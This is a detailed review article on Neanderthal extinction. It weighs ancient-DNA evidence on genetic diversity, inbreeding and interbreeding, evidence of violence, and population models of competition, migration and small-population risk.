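Here μ is the chance that a given position mutates in one generation. Nₑ is the effective population size, the size of an idealized, randomly mating population with the same genetic diversity. Nₑ is usually well below the actual number of individuals, partly because some adults have many children and others have none.

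The best-preserved genome from Goyet has a heterozygosity of 0.000151, or about three differences in every 20,000 positions, much lower than in people today. With a mutation rate of 1.25 per 100 million positions, a common estimate for humans, the formula gives an effective size of about 3,000. *A simple analytical model for Neanderthal disappearance due to genetic dilution* cites earlier work that put the actual number of Neanderthals between 5,000 and 70,000, living in bands of about 50.

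Heterozygosity reflects the average over a very long time, because a population of effective size Nₑ loses only 1/(2Nₑ) of it per generation. At an effective size of 1,000, the loss is about 5 percent in a hundred generations, or roughly 3,000 years, so a collapse shortly before extinction would barely show. Geneticists can recover more of the history by comparing an individual's two copies of the genome stretch by stretch. The more the copies differ in a stretch, the longer ago their common ancestor lived. If many stretches trace back to ancestors in the same period, the population was probably small then.

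Inbreeding leaves long stretches of DNA where a person's two copies of a chromosome are identical, because both parents inherited them from the same ancestor. Chromosomes swap pieces in every generation, so the stretches are shorter the further back that ancestor lived. Geneticists measure them in centimorgans, and a stretch of one centimorgan has about a 1 percent chance of being broken up in a generation. If the shared ancestor lived g generations ago, the average length is about 100/(2g) centimorgans, which is 10 for five generations and 2.5 for twenty. Long stretches suggest that close relatives had children together, while many short ones suggest that the population had been small for a long time.

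Until recently, most of the good Neanderthal genomes came from the Altai Mountains in Siberia, at the eastern edge of the Neanderthals' range. One belonged to a girl whose parents were as closely related as half-siblings. The explainer *Q&A: Where did the Neanderthals go?* took her genome as evidence of a population that stayed small and "just kept dwindling". But *Genetic insights into the social organization of Neanderthals* distinguishes a community, whose members live together, from a population, a wider set of connected communities. People in a community of 50 can avoid inbreeding if they find partners in other communities.

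### The Neanderthals of the Meuse Basin

Bossoms Mesa and colleagues tested this picture in the west in a study published in June 2026. They collected DNA from late Neanderthals in Belgium's Meuse Basin and in France, estimated to have lived between about 49,800 and 40,000 years ago. They describe the sample as 27 Neanderthals from ten sites, but some of the bones came from the same person. Nature Asia counts 27 remains from at least 11 individuals. Most of the DNA was in poor condition, but a thigh bone from Goyet yielded a high-quality genome, the fifth from any Neanderthal. The bone came from a female who lived about 45,000 years ago.

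Between 6.6 and 22.3 percent of her genome, depending on the error rate the researchers assume, consists of stretches that both parents inherited from a shared ancestor. Her total is similar to that of a Neanderthal from Vindija in Croatia, and neither has the many long stretches (above 10 centimorgans) found in the Siberian genomes. Her parents were therefore probably not close relatives, although her ancestors had lived in a fairly small population for a long time.

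In a separate test, the researchers looked for family ties among 15 of the remains. Apart from bones that belonged to the same person, they found no relatives as close as first cousins. This is little evidence about whom these individuals mated with. Only the one high-quality genome could show whether someone's parents were related. News reports have sometimes merged the kinship result with the result from that genome. For example, *The Neanderthal extinction mystery just got even stranger* (Day, 2026) reports "almost no mating between close relatives" in the group as a whole.

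Bossoms Mesa and colleagues also checked whether harmful mutations had built up over time, as they have in some endangered species. None of their three measures differed significantly between early and late Neanderthals. Two came fairly close to significance, though, and with so few genomes the tests could have missed a modest change. The result is therefore stronger evidence against a severe buildup of harmful mutations than against a slight one.

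Neanderthals elsewhere may have had less genetic diversity. *Possible Further Evidence of Low Genetic Diversity* describes at least thirteen Neanderthals from El Sidrón in Spain, about 49,000 years old, whose DNA and malformed neck bones suggest a small community with little diversity. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The last Neanderthals in northwestern Europe had greater genetic diversity*, Ana Marín-Arroyo, a prehistorian at the University of Cantabria, accepts that the Belgian results rule out low diversity as a universal cause of extinction, but wants data from other regions before anyone generalizes from them.

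### One maternal line across Europe

A few months earlier, in March 2026, Fotiadou, Pedersen and colleagues had reported a bleaker picture in *Archaeogenetic insights into the demographic history of Late Neanderthals*. They studied mitochondrial DNA, which children inherit only from their mothers. They added ten new sequences to 49 published ones and found that 20 of the 22 late Neanderthals belonged to a single branch that stretched from Spain to the Caucasus. This branch began to diversify about 65,000 years ago, give or take roughly 10,000 years. Earlier European Neanderthals had belonged to several older branches.

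The archaeological record shows a contraction at about the same time. During a severe cold period between 70,000 and 60,000 years ago, Neanderthal sites were most concentrated in southern France, then spread out again. Fotiadou and colleagues conclude that one group survived in a refuge in southwestern France and that its descendants replaced most other Neanderthals in Europe. They also estimate that the effective population size fell rapidly from about 44,500 years ago and reached its minimum about 42,000 years ago.

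Mitochondrial DNA can exaggerate this kind of replacement. It passes from mother to child as a single unit, so it records only one of a population's many family trees, and a maternal line can take over or die out by chance. The Y chromosome, which passes from father to son, suggests a less drastic replacement. Bossoms Mesa and colleagues found that late Neanderthal males in Belgium carried Y chromosomes from branches that had separated about 118,000 years ago, so several old male lines survived the cold. They also found an older maternal line in a tooth from Couvin in Belgium. That line may have survived too, but the tooth's age is disputed. Animal bones in the same layer date to 50,000 to 44,000 years ago, while the tooth's DNA suggests about 69,000. Fotiadou and colleagues say that more nuclear genomes, which include DNA from both parents, are needed to show how complete the replacement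 was.

The two studies mostly describe different times, so they conflict less than the headlines suggest. The contraction came about 20,000 years before the Goyet female was born. Over many generations, a few survivors can give rise to a large population in which most parents are not close relatives, as happened among people outside Africa. The Belgian and Croatian Neanderthals separated about 54,000 years ago, after the spread from the refuge had begun, which also fits this sequence. The Belgian Neanderthals were better connected than those in Siberia, but much less diverse than people today.

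The final decline is harder to assess. The Goyet female lived around the time it began, so her genome cannot show whether it happened. The only evidence for it comes from maternal lines, and heavy sampling at a few sites can make this kind of reconstruction show a recent decline that didn't occur. If the decline was real, it took only about 2,500 years, which makes slow genetic decay an unlikely cause. In *Ancient DNA Reveals a Genetic Surprise in The Last Neanderthals* (Cockerill, 2026), Bossoms Mesa says the results "do not rule out the possibility of demographic vulnerability". Even a healthy, well-connected population can be so small that it dies out from a slight excess of deaths over births.

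### Thorin's lineage

One of the two late Neanderthals outside the main maternal branch is an adult male from Grotte Mandrin, nicknamed Thorin. Slimak and colleagues estimate that his lineage separated from that of other late Neanderthals about 103,000 years ago. They found no sign of later mixing with those Neanderthals or of recent mixing with modern humans. About 7 percent of his genome lies in long stretches where the copies from his two parents are identical, some long enough to suggest recent inbreeding. His closest known relative is a Neanderthal from Gibraltar.

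Slimak and colleagues conclude that Thorin's people had been isolated for about 50,000 years, although other Neanderthals lived in neighbouring regions. They suggest that such isolation left Neanderthals vulnerable when they faced modern humans, who had much wider social networks.

The palaeoanthropologist John Hawks rejects this conclusion. In *The impressive genetic diversity of the last Neanderthals*, he argues that the 50,000 years are the time between the two lineages' common ancestor and Thorin, and that the two groups need not have been neighbours throughout. If the ancestors of the other Neanderthals lived far to the east and moved into western Europe late, the lineages could have stayed apart without either group avoiding the other. He compares Thorin's inbreeding to that of people in societies where cousins often marry, and points out that some present-day African populations also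 separated more than 50,000 years ago.

Hawks's objection is strong, because a single genome cannot show where a person's ancestors lived. It also fits the expansion that Fotiadou and colleagues describe, though they place its source in southwestern France rather than the east. Thorin's age is also uncertain. The excavators date him to between 52,000 and 42,000 years ago, and their latest finds suggest the younger end of that range. But his mitochondrial DNA has few mutations, as if he had lived about 100,000 years ago. Chemical traces in one of his teeth point to a cold, open landscape, which fits the excavators' dates better than the warm period that the DNA implies.

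### Interbreeding in both directions

Modern humans and their ancestors met Neanderthals long before the final overlap. In 2024, Li, Comi and colleagues looked for modern human DNA in Neanderthal genomes in *Recurrent gene flow between Neanderthals and modern humans*. Because modern humans were more diverse, their DNA should raise heterozygosity wherever it occurs. Li and colleagues estimate that it makes up 2.5 percent of the Vindija genome and 3.7 percent of an older genome from the Altai. Smithsonian magazine dates the interbreeding to 250,000–200,000 and 120,000–100,000 years ago. A 2026 paper, *Hypothesis: A modern human range expansion*, cites a higher figure of about 5 percent, from 300,000–200,000 years ago. The modern human DNA had also made the Neanderthal population look larger than it was, and correcting for it lowers estimates of the population's size by about 20 percent.

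DNA later passed the other way, from Neanderthals to modern humans. *Neanderthal ancestry through time* (Iasi, Chintalapati and colleagues, 2024) compared more than 300 ancient and present-day genomes and traced most Neanderthal DNA in modern humans to one extended period, between 50,500 and 43,500 years ago. Most people outside Africa still carry 1 to 2 percent Neanderthal DNA, according to the Max Planck Society's *New timeline for Neandertal gene flow event*. The middle of that period is probably more reliable than its length. *An Extended Admixture Pulse Model Reveals the Limitations to Human–Neandertal Introgression Dating* (Iasi, Ringbauer and Peter, 2021) showed with simulations that DNA segments give a good average date for interbreeding, but reveal its duration only if it was very recent. Genomes from people who lived 45,000 years ago help in estimating the duration, because for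 them the interbreeding was recent.

All known traces of interbreeding during the final overlap are in modern humans. Bossoms Mesa and colleagues count 13 genomes of modern humans from Eurasia who lived more than 40,000 years ago. All 13 people had Neanderthal ancestry, and four had a Neanderthal ancestor only four to ten generations back. Nobody has found a late Neanderthal with a recent modern human ancestor. If a Neanderthal had a modern human ancestor within the previous 500 generations, some segments of modern human DNA in its genome should be longer than one centimorgan. The longest that Bossoms Mesa and colleagues found was 0.41 centimorgans.

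Only 16 Neanderthals from the last 10,000 years before they disappeared have yielded nuclear DNA. If one in ten had carried DNA from recent interbreeding with modern humans, a random sample of 16 would include none of them about 19 percent of the time. The sample is also far from random, since much of it comes from Belgium and nearby France. The Neanderthal DNA in people today is slightly closer to the genome from Vindija, in Croatia, than to the one from Goyet, in Belgium, so most of the interbreeding probably happened outside Belgium and nearby France.

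If the one-sided pattern is real, it may be because the children of mixed couples grew up mainly in modern human groups, or because the rate of failed pregnancies depended on which parent was Neanderthal. Carles Lalueza-Fox, a geneticist quoted in Live Science's *Some of the last surviving Neanderthals were remarkably diverse*, suspects that modern humans accepted such children and Neanderthals did not. Chris Stringer of the Natural History Museum in London told Day that Neanderthals may have been losing fertile members to modern human groups. If so, they could have disappeared without being outcompeted for food. But DNA cannot show whether those who left did so willingly, because abduction and marriage leave the same genetic trace.

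### Wounds and butchered bones

Goyet has the clearest evidence of violence among late Neanderthals. Cosnefroy and colleagues examined 101 remains from at least six individuals who lived between about 45,000 and 41,000 years ago. Nearly a third of the bones have marks from human activity. Someone had cut off the flesh, broken bones for their marrow and used some of the fragments to sharpen stone tools, much as they had done with the horses and reindeer in the same cave.

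The six were four adult or adolescent females, a young boy and a newborn boy. The newborn's bone has no cut marks. The females were short and slightly built, and sulphur in their bones shows they had not grown up locally. Cosnefroy and colleagues drew random groups of six from model populations 10,000 times, and this mix of ages and sexes came up in less than 2 percent of draws. They conclude that the attackers chose outsiders, perhaps to weaken a rival group.

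The attackers were probably other Neanderthals. Neanderthals used human bones as tools at other sites, and archaeologists have not found this practice among later modern humans in Europe, but Cosnefroy and colleagues do not entirely rule out modern humans. The cut marks prove butchery but not killing, and the excavators, who worked in the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, left no field data to show whether the bones came from one event or several. Goyet may be a case of violent competition between groups of Neanderthals, which could have weakened them before any newcomers arrived. The thirteen Neanderthals at El Sidrón were also cannibalized, but they included both sexes and many children, and researchers think members of their own group ate them.

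Evidence of violence between the two populations is much weaker. The best-known possible victim is a Neanderthal man from Shanidar Cave in Iraq with a partly healed cut in one rib. In *Shanidar 3 Neandertal rib puncture wound and paleolithic weaponry*, Churchill and colleagues (2009) tested weapons on animal carcasses and found that a light thrown spear matched the wound best. They associated such spears with modern humans but could not exclude other causes. *Evidence for interpersonal violence in the St. Césaire Neanderthal* (Zollikofer and colleagues, 2002) describes a healed skull fracture from a sharp blade, but the attacker could have come from either population. Neanderthals do not seem to have been unusually prone to injury. In *Similar cranial trauma prevalence among Neanderthals and Upper Palaeolithic modern humans*, Beier and colleagues (2018) found head injuries about equally common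 in both populations.

With so few skeletons, the lack of clear victims does not show that the replacement was peaceful. Many fatal wounds damage only soft tissue, and most of these skeletons are incomplete. If modern humans killed one in twenty Neanderthals, and one in three of those killings left a recognizable mark on a surviving bone, a sample of 30 individuals would show no trace of the killings about 60 percent of the time.

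Killing on that scale could still have wiped out the Neanderthals, unless extra births made up for it. With a life expectancy of 25 years, about 4 percent of a stable population dies each year. If killings caused a twentieth of those deaths, they removed 0.2 percent of the population a year. In the worked example of competitive exclusion, a population died out while shrinking by 0.16 percent a year. Such killings would be too rare to show in the known skeletons, and an equally small shortfall in food or births could also have wiped out the Neanderthals.

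## Did modern humans outcompete the Neanderthals?

Bones and DNA cannot show why the Neanderthals' numbers fell, so researchers have modeled the Neanderthal and modern human populations to find the conditions under which Neanderthals disappear at about the right time. In most of these models, modern humans contribute to the extinction, but the models differ on whether modern humans had to be better at anything.

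### How small an advantage is enough

The archaeologist Ezra Zubrow published one of the first such models in *The Demographic Modelling of Neanderthal Extinction* (1989). He gave each population a table of births and deaths by age, let the two interact, and varied how much their rates differed. A mortality difference of about 2 percent was enough to eliminate the Neanderthals within around 30 generations, or roughly a thousand years.

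Whether 2 percent is a small difference depends on the period it covers. A population that loses an extra 2 percent in each generation is still at 55 percent of its original size after 30 generations. If it loses an extra 2 percent every year and nothing offsets the loss, 10,000 people fall to one in about 460 years. But where 4 percent of people die in a normal year, that extra loss would increase deaths by half, so the disadvantage would not be slight.

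Zubrow assumed the gap rather than measuring it, and it is unlikely to be measurable from skeletons. Researchers would need nearly 10,000 skeletons from each population to distinguish 50 percent child mortality from 52 percent, and only a few dozen are usable. In *Late Pleistocene adult mortality patterns and modern human establishment* (2011), Erik Trinkaus found that adults in both populations died at similar ages. If modern humans had a demographic advantage, it was probably in births or in the survival of children.

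### Did they live in the same places?

Competitive exclusion also requires the two populations to live on some of the same resources. Banks, d'Errico and colleagues (2008), in *Neanderthal Extinction by Competitive Exclusion*, reconstructed both populations' niches over three climate phases: a mostly mild one (43,300 to 40,200 years ago), a very cold and dry one (40,200 to 38,600) and another mild one (38,600 to 36,500). For each phase, they gave a computer program the locations of reliably dated sites and a climate simulation. The program looked for combinations of temperature, rainfall and terrain that distinguished the occupied places, then mapped everywhere else in Europe with similar conditions. They produced ten versions of each map.

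In the first two phases the niches overlapped broadly, although southern Iberia suited only Neanderthals. In the third phase modern humans spread into a wider range of conditions, while Neanderthals kept only a strip near the Mediterranean. To test whether climate had caused this retreat, Banks and colleagues mapped where the conditions of the Neanderthals' cold-phase niche existed in the mild phase that followed. The suitable area had grown, so Neanderthals were losing territory when the climate should have let them expand. Banks and colleagues concluded that modern humans had pushed them out.

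This argument works only if the model can predict where Neanderthals lived in a phase whose data were not used to build it. Banks and colleagues tested this with nine Neanderthal sites from the cold phase and five from the last phase. If it can, more sites should fall inside the area it marks as suitable than would by chance.

| Phase predicted | How many of the ten maps agree | Share of the region marked suitable | Sites inside it | Sites expected by chance | Probability of doing at least this well by chance |
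|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cold phase | All | 23% | 1 of 9 | 2.1 | 0.91 |
| Cold phase | Most | 38% | 4 of 9 | 3.4 | 0.47 |
| Cold phase | Any | 58% | 8 of 9 | 5.3 | 0.06 |
| Last phase | All | 46% | 3 of 5 | 2.3 | 0.43 |
| Last phase | Most | 57% | 4 of 5 | 2.8 | 0.28 |
| Last phase | Any | 65% | 4 of 5 | 3.2 | 0.42 |

Researchers usually want a probability below 0.05 before they rule out chance, and none of these six results is that low. Banks and colleagues wrote that both Neanderthal predictions passed, but their published probabilities for the last phase run from 0.06 to 0.14. Even those are too low, because they count only outcomes better than the one observed, while the standard test, used in the last column here, also counts the observed outcome. The predictions for modern humans, with 17 and 24 sites, pass easily under either calculation. With five sites, a good model could fail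 by bad luck, so the test does not refute the argument, but it offers very little support for it.

The dates are another problem. If Neanderthals disappeared about 40,000 years ago, before the last phase began, some of the five late sites are probably older than their radiocarbon dates suggest. Banks and colleagues also attributed the Châtelperronian tools to Neanderthals, but Slimak and others now attribute them to modern humans. Reassigning those sites to modern humans would change the estimated niches of both populations.

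In a newer study, *Spatial resilience and population replacement in Europe during MIS 3*, Burke, Pomeroy and colleagues (2026) found much less overlap. They modelled the habitats of both populations between about 60,000 and 35,000 years ago. The ranges overlapped by no more than 5 percent of either population's habitat, according to Ancient Origins' *Study Rules Out Climate and Competition as Sole Causes of Neanderthal Extinction*. This small overlap could mean that the two populations preferred different places and rarely competed, or that modern humans had already displaced Neanderthals wherever they met. It is hard to tell which, because sites record only where a population actually lived (its realized niche), and a successful competitor shrinks its rival's range.

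### Did they hunt the same animals?

Bone chemistry gives more direct evidence of how much the two diets overlapped. The share of heavy nitrogen rises by about three to five parts per thousand with each step up the food chain, so the nitrogen in a bone shows roughly how much of a person's protein came from meat. Richards and Trinkaus compared the two populations in *Isotopic evidence for the diets of European Neanderthals and early modern humans* (2009). Neanderthals had values like those of wolves and hyenas, which suggests that they got most of their protein from large herbivores. Modern humans' values varied more, and some probably ate fish or other food from rivers and the sea.

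*Stable isotopes reveal patterns of diet and mobility in the last Neandertals and first modern humans in Europe* (Wißing et al., 2019) reports that Neanderthals and modern humans at Goyet cave in Belgium had nearly the same diet, with both relying heavily on mammoth and reindeer. They lived there thousands of years apart, so they never competed for the same herds, but the bones show that they would have eaten the same food if they had met.

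The method can make a population that lived partly on starchy plants look like pure meat-eaters, because bone nitrogen comes mainly from protein. Beasley, Lesnik and Speth proposed in *Neanderthals, hypercarnivores, and maggots* (2025) that some of the high Neanderthal nitrogen values came from eating maggots along with stored meat. Sharing prey also matters for competition only if the supply of prey limited the two populations, and it would not have if winter cold or disease kept both small.

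The dietary evidence therefore supports a large overlap. The overlap may have been larger on the northern plains, where there was little to eat except big game, than on the Mediterranean coast. The evidence does not give a competition coefficient, and every model has to assume one.

### When culture sets the carrying capacity

If the two populations did compete for the same food, modern humans still had to win from a weak starting position, since they arrived in small groups in a continent that was already occupied. Gilpin, Feldman and Aoki (2016) offered an explanation in *An ecocultural model predicts Neanderthal extinction through competition with modern humans*. They started from the Lotka–Volterra competition equations and gave each population a second quantity, its level of culture, meaning its stock of tools and skills. Culture changes like this:

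dz/dt = δN − γz

Here z is the level of culture and N is the number of people. The first term stands for invention, which rises with N because more people might invent something. The second stands for the loss of skills that people forget or fail to pass on. A higher level of culture raises the carrying capacity, because people with better tools can get more food from the same land.

*The effect of spatial bottleneck on human eco-cultural range expansion* explains that this feedback can produce two stable states: a small population with little culture, or a large one with a lot. Suppose that land supports 100 people when their level of culture is below 200 and 300 people when it is above 200, and that in the long run a population can maintain a level of culture equal to its size. A population of 100 maintains a level of 100, which is too low to support more people, so it stays at 100. A population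 of 300 maintains a level of 300, which is enough to support all of them, so it stays at 300. The two populations may be equally intelligent, and differ only in which side of the threshold their history has left them on.

Suppose 20 modern humans, whose culture gives them a carrying capacity of 300, enter a valley with 100 Neanderthals. Both competition coefficients are 0.9 and both maximum growth rates are 2 percent a year. The modern humans increase by about 1.3 percent a year at first. The Neanderthals' carrying capacity is only 100 even without competitors, so their population is shrinking fast by the time the modern humans approach 300. The modern humans displace them despite starting as the smaller group.

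But 20 people cannot maintain a culture of 300 for long. If they lose 1 percent of their skills a year, their culture falls below the threshold after about 45 years, when they still number fewer than 40. Their carrying capacity then drops to 100, the same as the Neanderthals', and the two populations settle at about 53 each. If they lose only 0.1 percent a year, they grow large enough to maintain their culture before it falls to the threshold, and they win. Gilpin, Feldman and Aoki likewise found exclusion more likely when populations grow faster than culture changes. They also found it more likely when the competition coefficients depend on the gap in culture, so that the more skilled population takes a larger share of any food both want.

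In the model, modern humans could replace the Neanderthals without better brains or larger starting numbers, but they had to arrive with a higher level of culture, which Gilpin, Feldman and Aoki assume as a starting condition. Nobody has a scale for measuring "level of culture" from stone tools, and archaeologists disagree about how large the gap was. Each population's culture in the model also depends only on its own numbers, so Neanderthals cannot copy a better spear from their neighbours. If they could, the gap might close before modern humans took over.

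### Climate, competition and interbreeding together

In *Quantifying the potential causes of Neanderthal extinction* (2020), the climate scientist Axel Timmermann compared three proposed causes. His model simulates Neanderthals and modern humans across a map as they grow in number, migrate, compete and interbreed while temperature and vegetation change. He could strengthen or weaken each process and see whether the Neanderthals still disappeared when and where the archaeological record suggests.

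In Timmermann's simulations, abrupt climate change did not eliminate the Neanderthals. They lost ground in cold periods and recovered afterwards, as they had done many times before modern humans arrived. Interbreeding played a minor part. The simulations produced a realistic extinction only when Timmermann made modern humans considerably better at exploiting scarce food.

That advantage is a number in the model that he chose because it gave the right outcome. It could stand for better hunting, higher fertility or more resistance to disease. So the model estimates how large an advantage modern humans needed if its other assumptions are right, but it cannot confirm that they had one.

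Its result on climate has held up better. *Pathways at the Iberian crossroads*, a 2025 model of Spain and Portugal, found that two severe cold events greatly reduced the Neanderthal population but caused extinction only where the population was already fragile.

### 15,520 simulated Europes

The largest test so far is *Inter-band connectivity and climate shaped Neanderthal extinction and Homo sapiens' dispersal* (Vidal-Cordasco, Rodríguez-Gómez and Marín-Arroyo, 2026), published in *Science Advances* in November 2026. It first estimated how many people each part of Europe could feed. According to *Extinción de los neandertales*, on the science site RexMolón, the study reconstructed the region's resources in thousand-year steps from 55,000 to 27,000 years ago. Climate determines how much plants grow, and plant growth determines how many grazing animals the land can support. People got only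 part of that meat, because other large carnivores hunted the same herds. An earlier paper, Vidal-Cordasco and colleagues (2023), used the same kind of chain, feeding simulated climate into a vegetation model.

They then added simulated people to the map using an agent-based model, which tracks separate units and applies rules to each. Populations of Neanderthals and modern humans grew, moved, met and died out locally under many different model settings. In this kind of model, a group can disappear by chance.

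*Por qué desaparecieron los neandertales* (Rueda, 2026) describes simulations in which climate change alone rarely wiped out the Neanderthals. As Europe's ecosystems became much less productive between 45,000 and 40,000 years ago, the simulated Neanderthals vanished from some regions and retreated to the west and south. Their chances of survival fell sharply when large numbers of modern humans spread into land that Neanderthals already occupied. Most of the simulated extinctions happened between 48,000 and 39,000 years ago, which fits the period when the two populations overlapped in Europe.

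Modern humans did this damage mainly by preventing recovery. After a cold period emptied a valley, Neanderthals from nearby would normally have moved back in as the herds returned. If modern humans got there first, the loss became permanent. The next cold period then hit a smaller Neanderthal population with fewer places to recover from. Modern humans also separated the remaining Neanderthal groups, which made it harder for them to find partners or take in survivors from elsewhere.

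The most surprising result is that the arrival of modern humans made extinction more likely "without requiring a selective advantage". Suppose, as an invented example, that bad conditions empty a tenth of all territories every century and affect both populations equally. Neighbouring groups refill four-fifths of these territories in proportion to their numbers, and modern humans arriving from outside Europe take the rest. The Neanderthals' share of the land then falls by 2 percent a century and halves about every 3,400 years. Neither population is better at anything, but modern humans gain because they have a reserve outside Europe.

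This seems to contradict Timmermann, whose model needed modern humans to have a considerable advantage. Part of the difference probably comes from how the models treat small groups. If a model represents a population as a smooth density on a map, its last members can persist at very low numbers and spread again, so only a strong competitor can remove them. In a model of separate groups that need each other, isolation and chance also contribute to the extinction.

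Rueda also reports that modern humans reached densities up to 25 percent higher than Neanderthals, especially in central and eastern Europe. If the model's settings produced that difference, they gave modern humans a competitive advantage. By Chesson's rule, a population with 1.25 times the fitness of its rival excludes it whenever their niches overlap by more than 80 percent, and the isotope evidence makes that much overlap plausible in places. If the difference instead emerged during the runs, because connected groups lose fewer members to bad luck, it needs no separate explanation.

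Links between groups also protected the Neanderthals in the simulations. They died out in 16 percent of runs when their groups moved around widely, and in many more when they moved little. Genetic evidence of how connected they were is mixed. The genome of Thorin, in France, points to long isolation, but the one from Goyet does not.

Reports of the headline figures are hard to reconcile. Anthropology.net's *What 15,520 simulations say about Neanderthal extinction* (2026) states that 12,982 of the 15,520 runs fell into one group, and that Neanderthals died out in 98.2 percent of them. Rueda reports that Neanderthals died out in only 2 percent of runs where modern human numbers stayed low, and survived in the other 98 percent. These could be two different groups of runs, or one report may have reversed the other's figure. Neanderthals died out in at least 82 percent of all runs if the 98.2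 percent figure counts extinctions, but in at most 18 percent if it counts survivals.

Neither number would be the probability that modern humans caused the real extinction. The share of runs that end in extinction depends on which settings the researchers chose to try, and trying more settings with large modern human populations would raise it without adding evidence about the past. Comparing runs that differ in only one setting is more informative, because it shows the effect of that setting.

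ABC Color's *Un estudio vincula la expansión del Homo sapiens con la desaparición neandertal* (2026) reports only that the expansion of modern humans contributed to the Neanderthals' disappearance. The comparisons support this wording better than "the decisive role of our own species", the phrase used by EvoAdapta, the research group behind the study. In the model, the arrival of modern humans often decides whether Neanderthals recover, but it acts together with cold periods and broken links between groups, so the competition is weaker than in Gause's test tubes.

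### Fighting inside the coefficient

Live Science's *Did modern humans wipe out the Neanderthals?* separates direct causes of the extinction, such as violence, from indirect ones, such as disease and competition for resources. The competition equations cannot make this separation. Suppose that members of population 2 sometimes kill members of population 1, and let c be the chance that one particular member of population 2 kills one particular member of population 1 in a given year. Population 1 then changes like this:

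dx₁/dt = r₁x₁ (1 − (x₁ + a₁₂x₂) / K₁) − cx₁x₂

Collecting the terms that contain x₂ gives:

dx₁/dt = r₁x₁ (1 − (x₁ + (a₁₂ + cK₁/r₁)x₂) / K₁)

This is the original equation with a larger competition coefficient. In the earlier example, where both coefficients were 0.7, the weaker population survived at 31. If the rival population, at full strength, also kills 0.4 percent of the weaker one each year, the coefficient for the rival's effect rises from 0.7 to 0.87 and the weaker population dies out. With a life expectancy of 25 years, those killings would account for about one death in ten. A researcher who fitted the equation to the decline would get 0.87 and could not tell how much of it came from lost food and how much from killings. Deaths from a disease that the newcomers carried would raise the coefficient in the same way.

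The other models are also consistent with violence. Zubrow's extra 2 percent of deaths could have any cause. The maps that Banks and colleagues drew would look the same if modern humans had chased Neanderthals out of the north. In the model of Gilpin, Feldman and Aoki, a more advanced culture could mean better weapons as well as better hunting. And a Neanderthal group might fail to return to its valley because the game was gone, or because the people living there drove it away. These models show that Neanderthals could have disappeared without any killing, but not that they did. Feldman presumed there was some violence.

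## Could the Neanderthals have vanished without being outcompeted?

Many models of the extinction assume that modern humans were better at something, because the Neanderthals were the ones who vanished. Several researchers have built models without that assumption. In these models the Neanderthals disappear because of one-way migration, low numbers, a slight fall in births, or interbreeding.

### Migration and luck

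Feldman, who co-wrote the 2016 cultural model, tried the opposite assumption a year later. In *A parsimonious neutral model suggests Neanderthal replacement was determined by migration*, Kolodny and Feldman (2017) gave the two populations the same abilities.

Their model tracks whole bands of people. Europe, which here includes the Levant, holds a fixed number of bands, all Neanderthal at the start. Africa holds a fixed number of modern human bands. At each step, a randomly chosen band dies out, and a copy of another band from the same region takes over its territory. Every band in the region is equally likely to be copied. In one step out of ten, on average, a band from Africa also arrives in Europe and has the same chance of taking over the empty territory as each band already there.

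Suppose Europe has 100 bands. A newly arrived band gets an empty territory about once in 100 tries. Once it has one, its descendants have about a 1 in 100 chance of eventually holding all of Europe, the same as any other band's. About 10,000 bands must therefore arrive before one succeeds, and in that time each territory changes hands about 1,000 times. For most of this period Europe has few modern humans or none. The number of steps grows with the square of the number of bands, so doubling the bands to 200 quadruples the steps.

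The Neanderthals' disappearance is still certain, because migration goes only into Europe. More modern humans would arrive later if those in Europe died out, but no Neanderthals would be left anywhere to replace the last band.

Kolodny and Feldman also let Neanderthals migrate into Africa, although nobody has found evidence that they did. In one version Africa had 500 bands, Europe had 50, and equal numbers of migrants went each way. The Neanderthals took over both regions in only about 10 percent of runs, because a single band's descendants are less likely to take over 500 territories than 50.

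To test whether chance alone could have eliminated the Neanderthals fast enough, they compared their simulations with a 12,000-year overlap between Neanderthals and modern humans. For a population of 5,000 in bands of 50, they would reject the model only if a territory changed hands less often than about once every 500 years. Nobody knows the real rate. The figures they cite for recent traditional societies, which farm and live in much larger groups, range from about once every 80 years to once every 1,250.

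The model fits the timeline less well if there were more bands. In a second version of the model, only a neighbouring band could take over an empty territory. With 100 bands in Europe, each territory typically changed occupants 28 times before the Neanderthals disappeared, and with 500 bands it did so 694 times. To fit 694 changes into 12,000 years, each territory would need new occupants every 17 years, which is less than a generation. The highest estimate of the Neanderthal population, 70,000 people, would make 1,400 bands of 50. Kolodny and Feldman simulated at most 500 bands, and covered the high estimate by assuming that groups of 1,000 people died out together.

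The model also depends on the two populations having identical niches. If some parts of Europe suited Neanderthals a little better than they suited modern humans, Badali and Zilman's calculation implies that the Neanderthals could have survived there much longer.

Slight differences in ability matter less, because chance outweighs them in small populations. Kolodny and Feldman estimate that an advantage of 0.01 percent or less would have had little effect across Europe, and that even 1 percent might not have mattered where only a few hundred people met. They also question the main evidence that modern humans were more capable, the burst of new tools and art in Europe around the time the Neanderthals disappeared. The two populations in the Levant left indistinguishable tools before the replacement, so the burst may have resulted from modern humans' expansion rather than caused it.

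Future excavations could test the model. A population with a strong advantage should spread steadily once it has a foothold, while one that spreads by luck should sometimes gain a lot of ground and then lose it. At the Grotte Mandrin rock shelter, Neanderthals returned after modern humans had moved in. This is the kind of reversal we would expect if modern humans spread by luck, but evidence from one site isn't enough to show that they spread this way across the continent.

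Kolodny and Feldman assume that the two populations were equally able, but they allow for bands that die out in fights over territory, as long as neither population is better at fighting.

### Populations too small to last

In *Inbreeding, Allee effects and stochasticity*, Vaesen, Scherjon and colleagues (2019) simulated Neanderthal populations of 50, 100, 500, 1,000 and 5,000 over 10,000 years, with no modern humans present. They used software that conservation biologists developed for endangered animals. They gave the Neanderthals the birth and death rates of recent hunter-gatherers, which made the populations grow by about 0.8 percent a year. Then they made inbreeding more harmful, or made births rarer at low numbers, until at least one run in ten ended in extinction.

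Inbreeding was a minor danger. The harm it does depends on how many damaging mutations people carry in only one of their two copies of the genome, where they usually have little effect. At the levels geneticists estimate for modern humans, only the simulated population of 50 was at risk of extinction, and it died out in about one run in ten. Even if the Neanderthals had lived in a hundred isolated bands of 50, they would have vanished only if every band had died out.

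The June 2026 genomes further weaken the case for inbreeding as a cause of the extinction, because the Goyet female's parents were probably not close relatives and harmful mutations did not build up significantly over time. *Skeletal Anomalies in The Neandertal Family of El Sidrón (Spain)* (Ríos, Kivell and colleagues, 2019) argued that inbreeding played a role, and it may have done so in some regions. Neanderthals may also have carried a heavy load of harmful mutations all along. Vaesen and colleagues cite an estimate by Harris and Nielsen that this load made Neanderthals at least 40 percent less fit than modern humans. If that is right, the simulations underestimated the danger of inbreeding.

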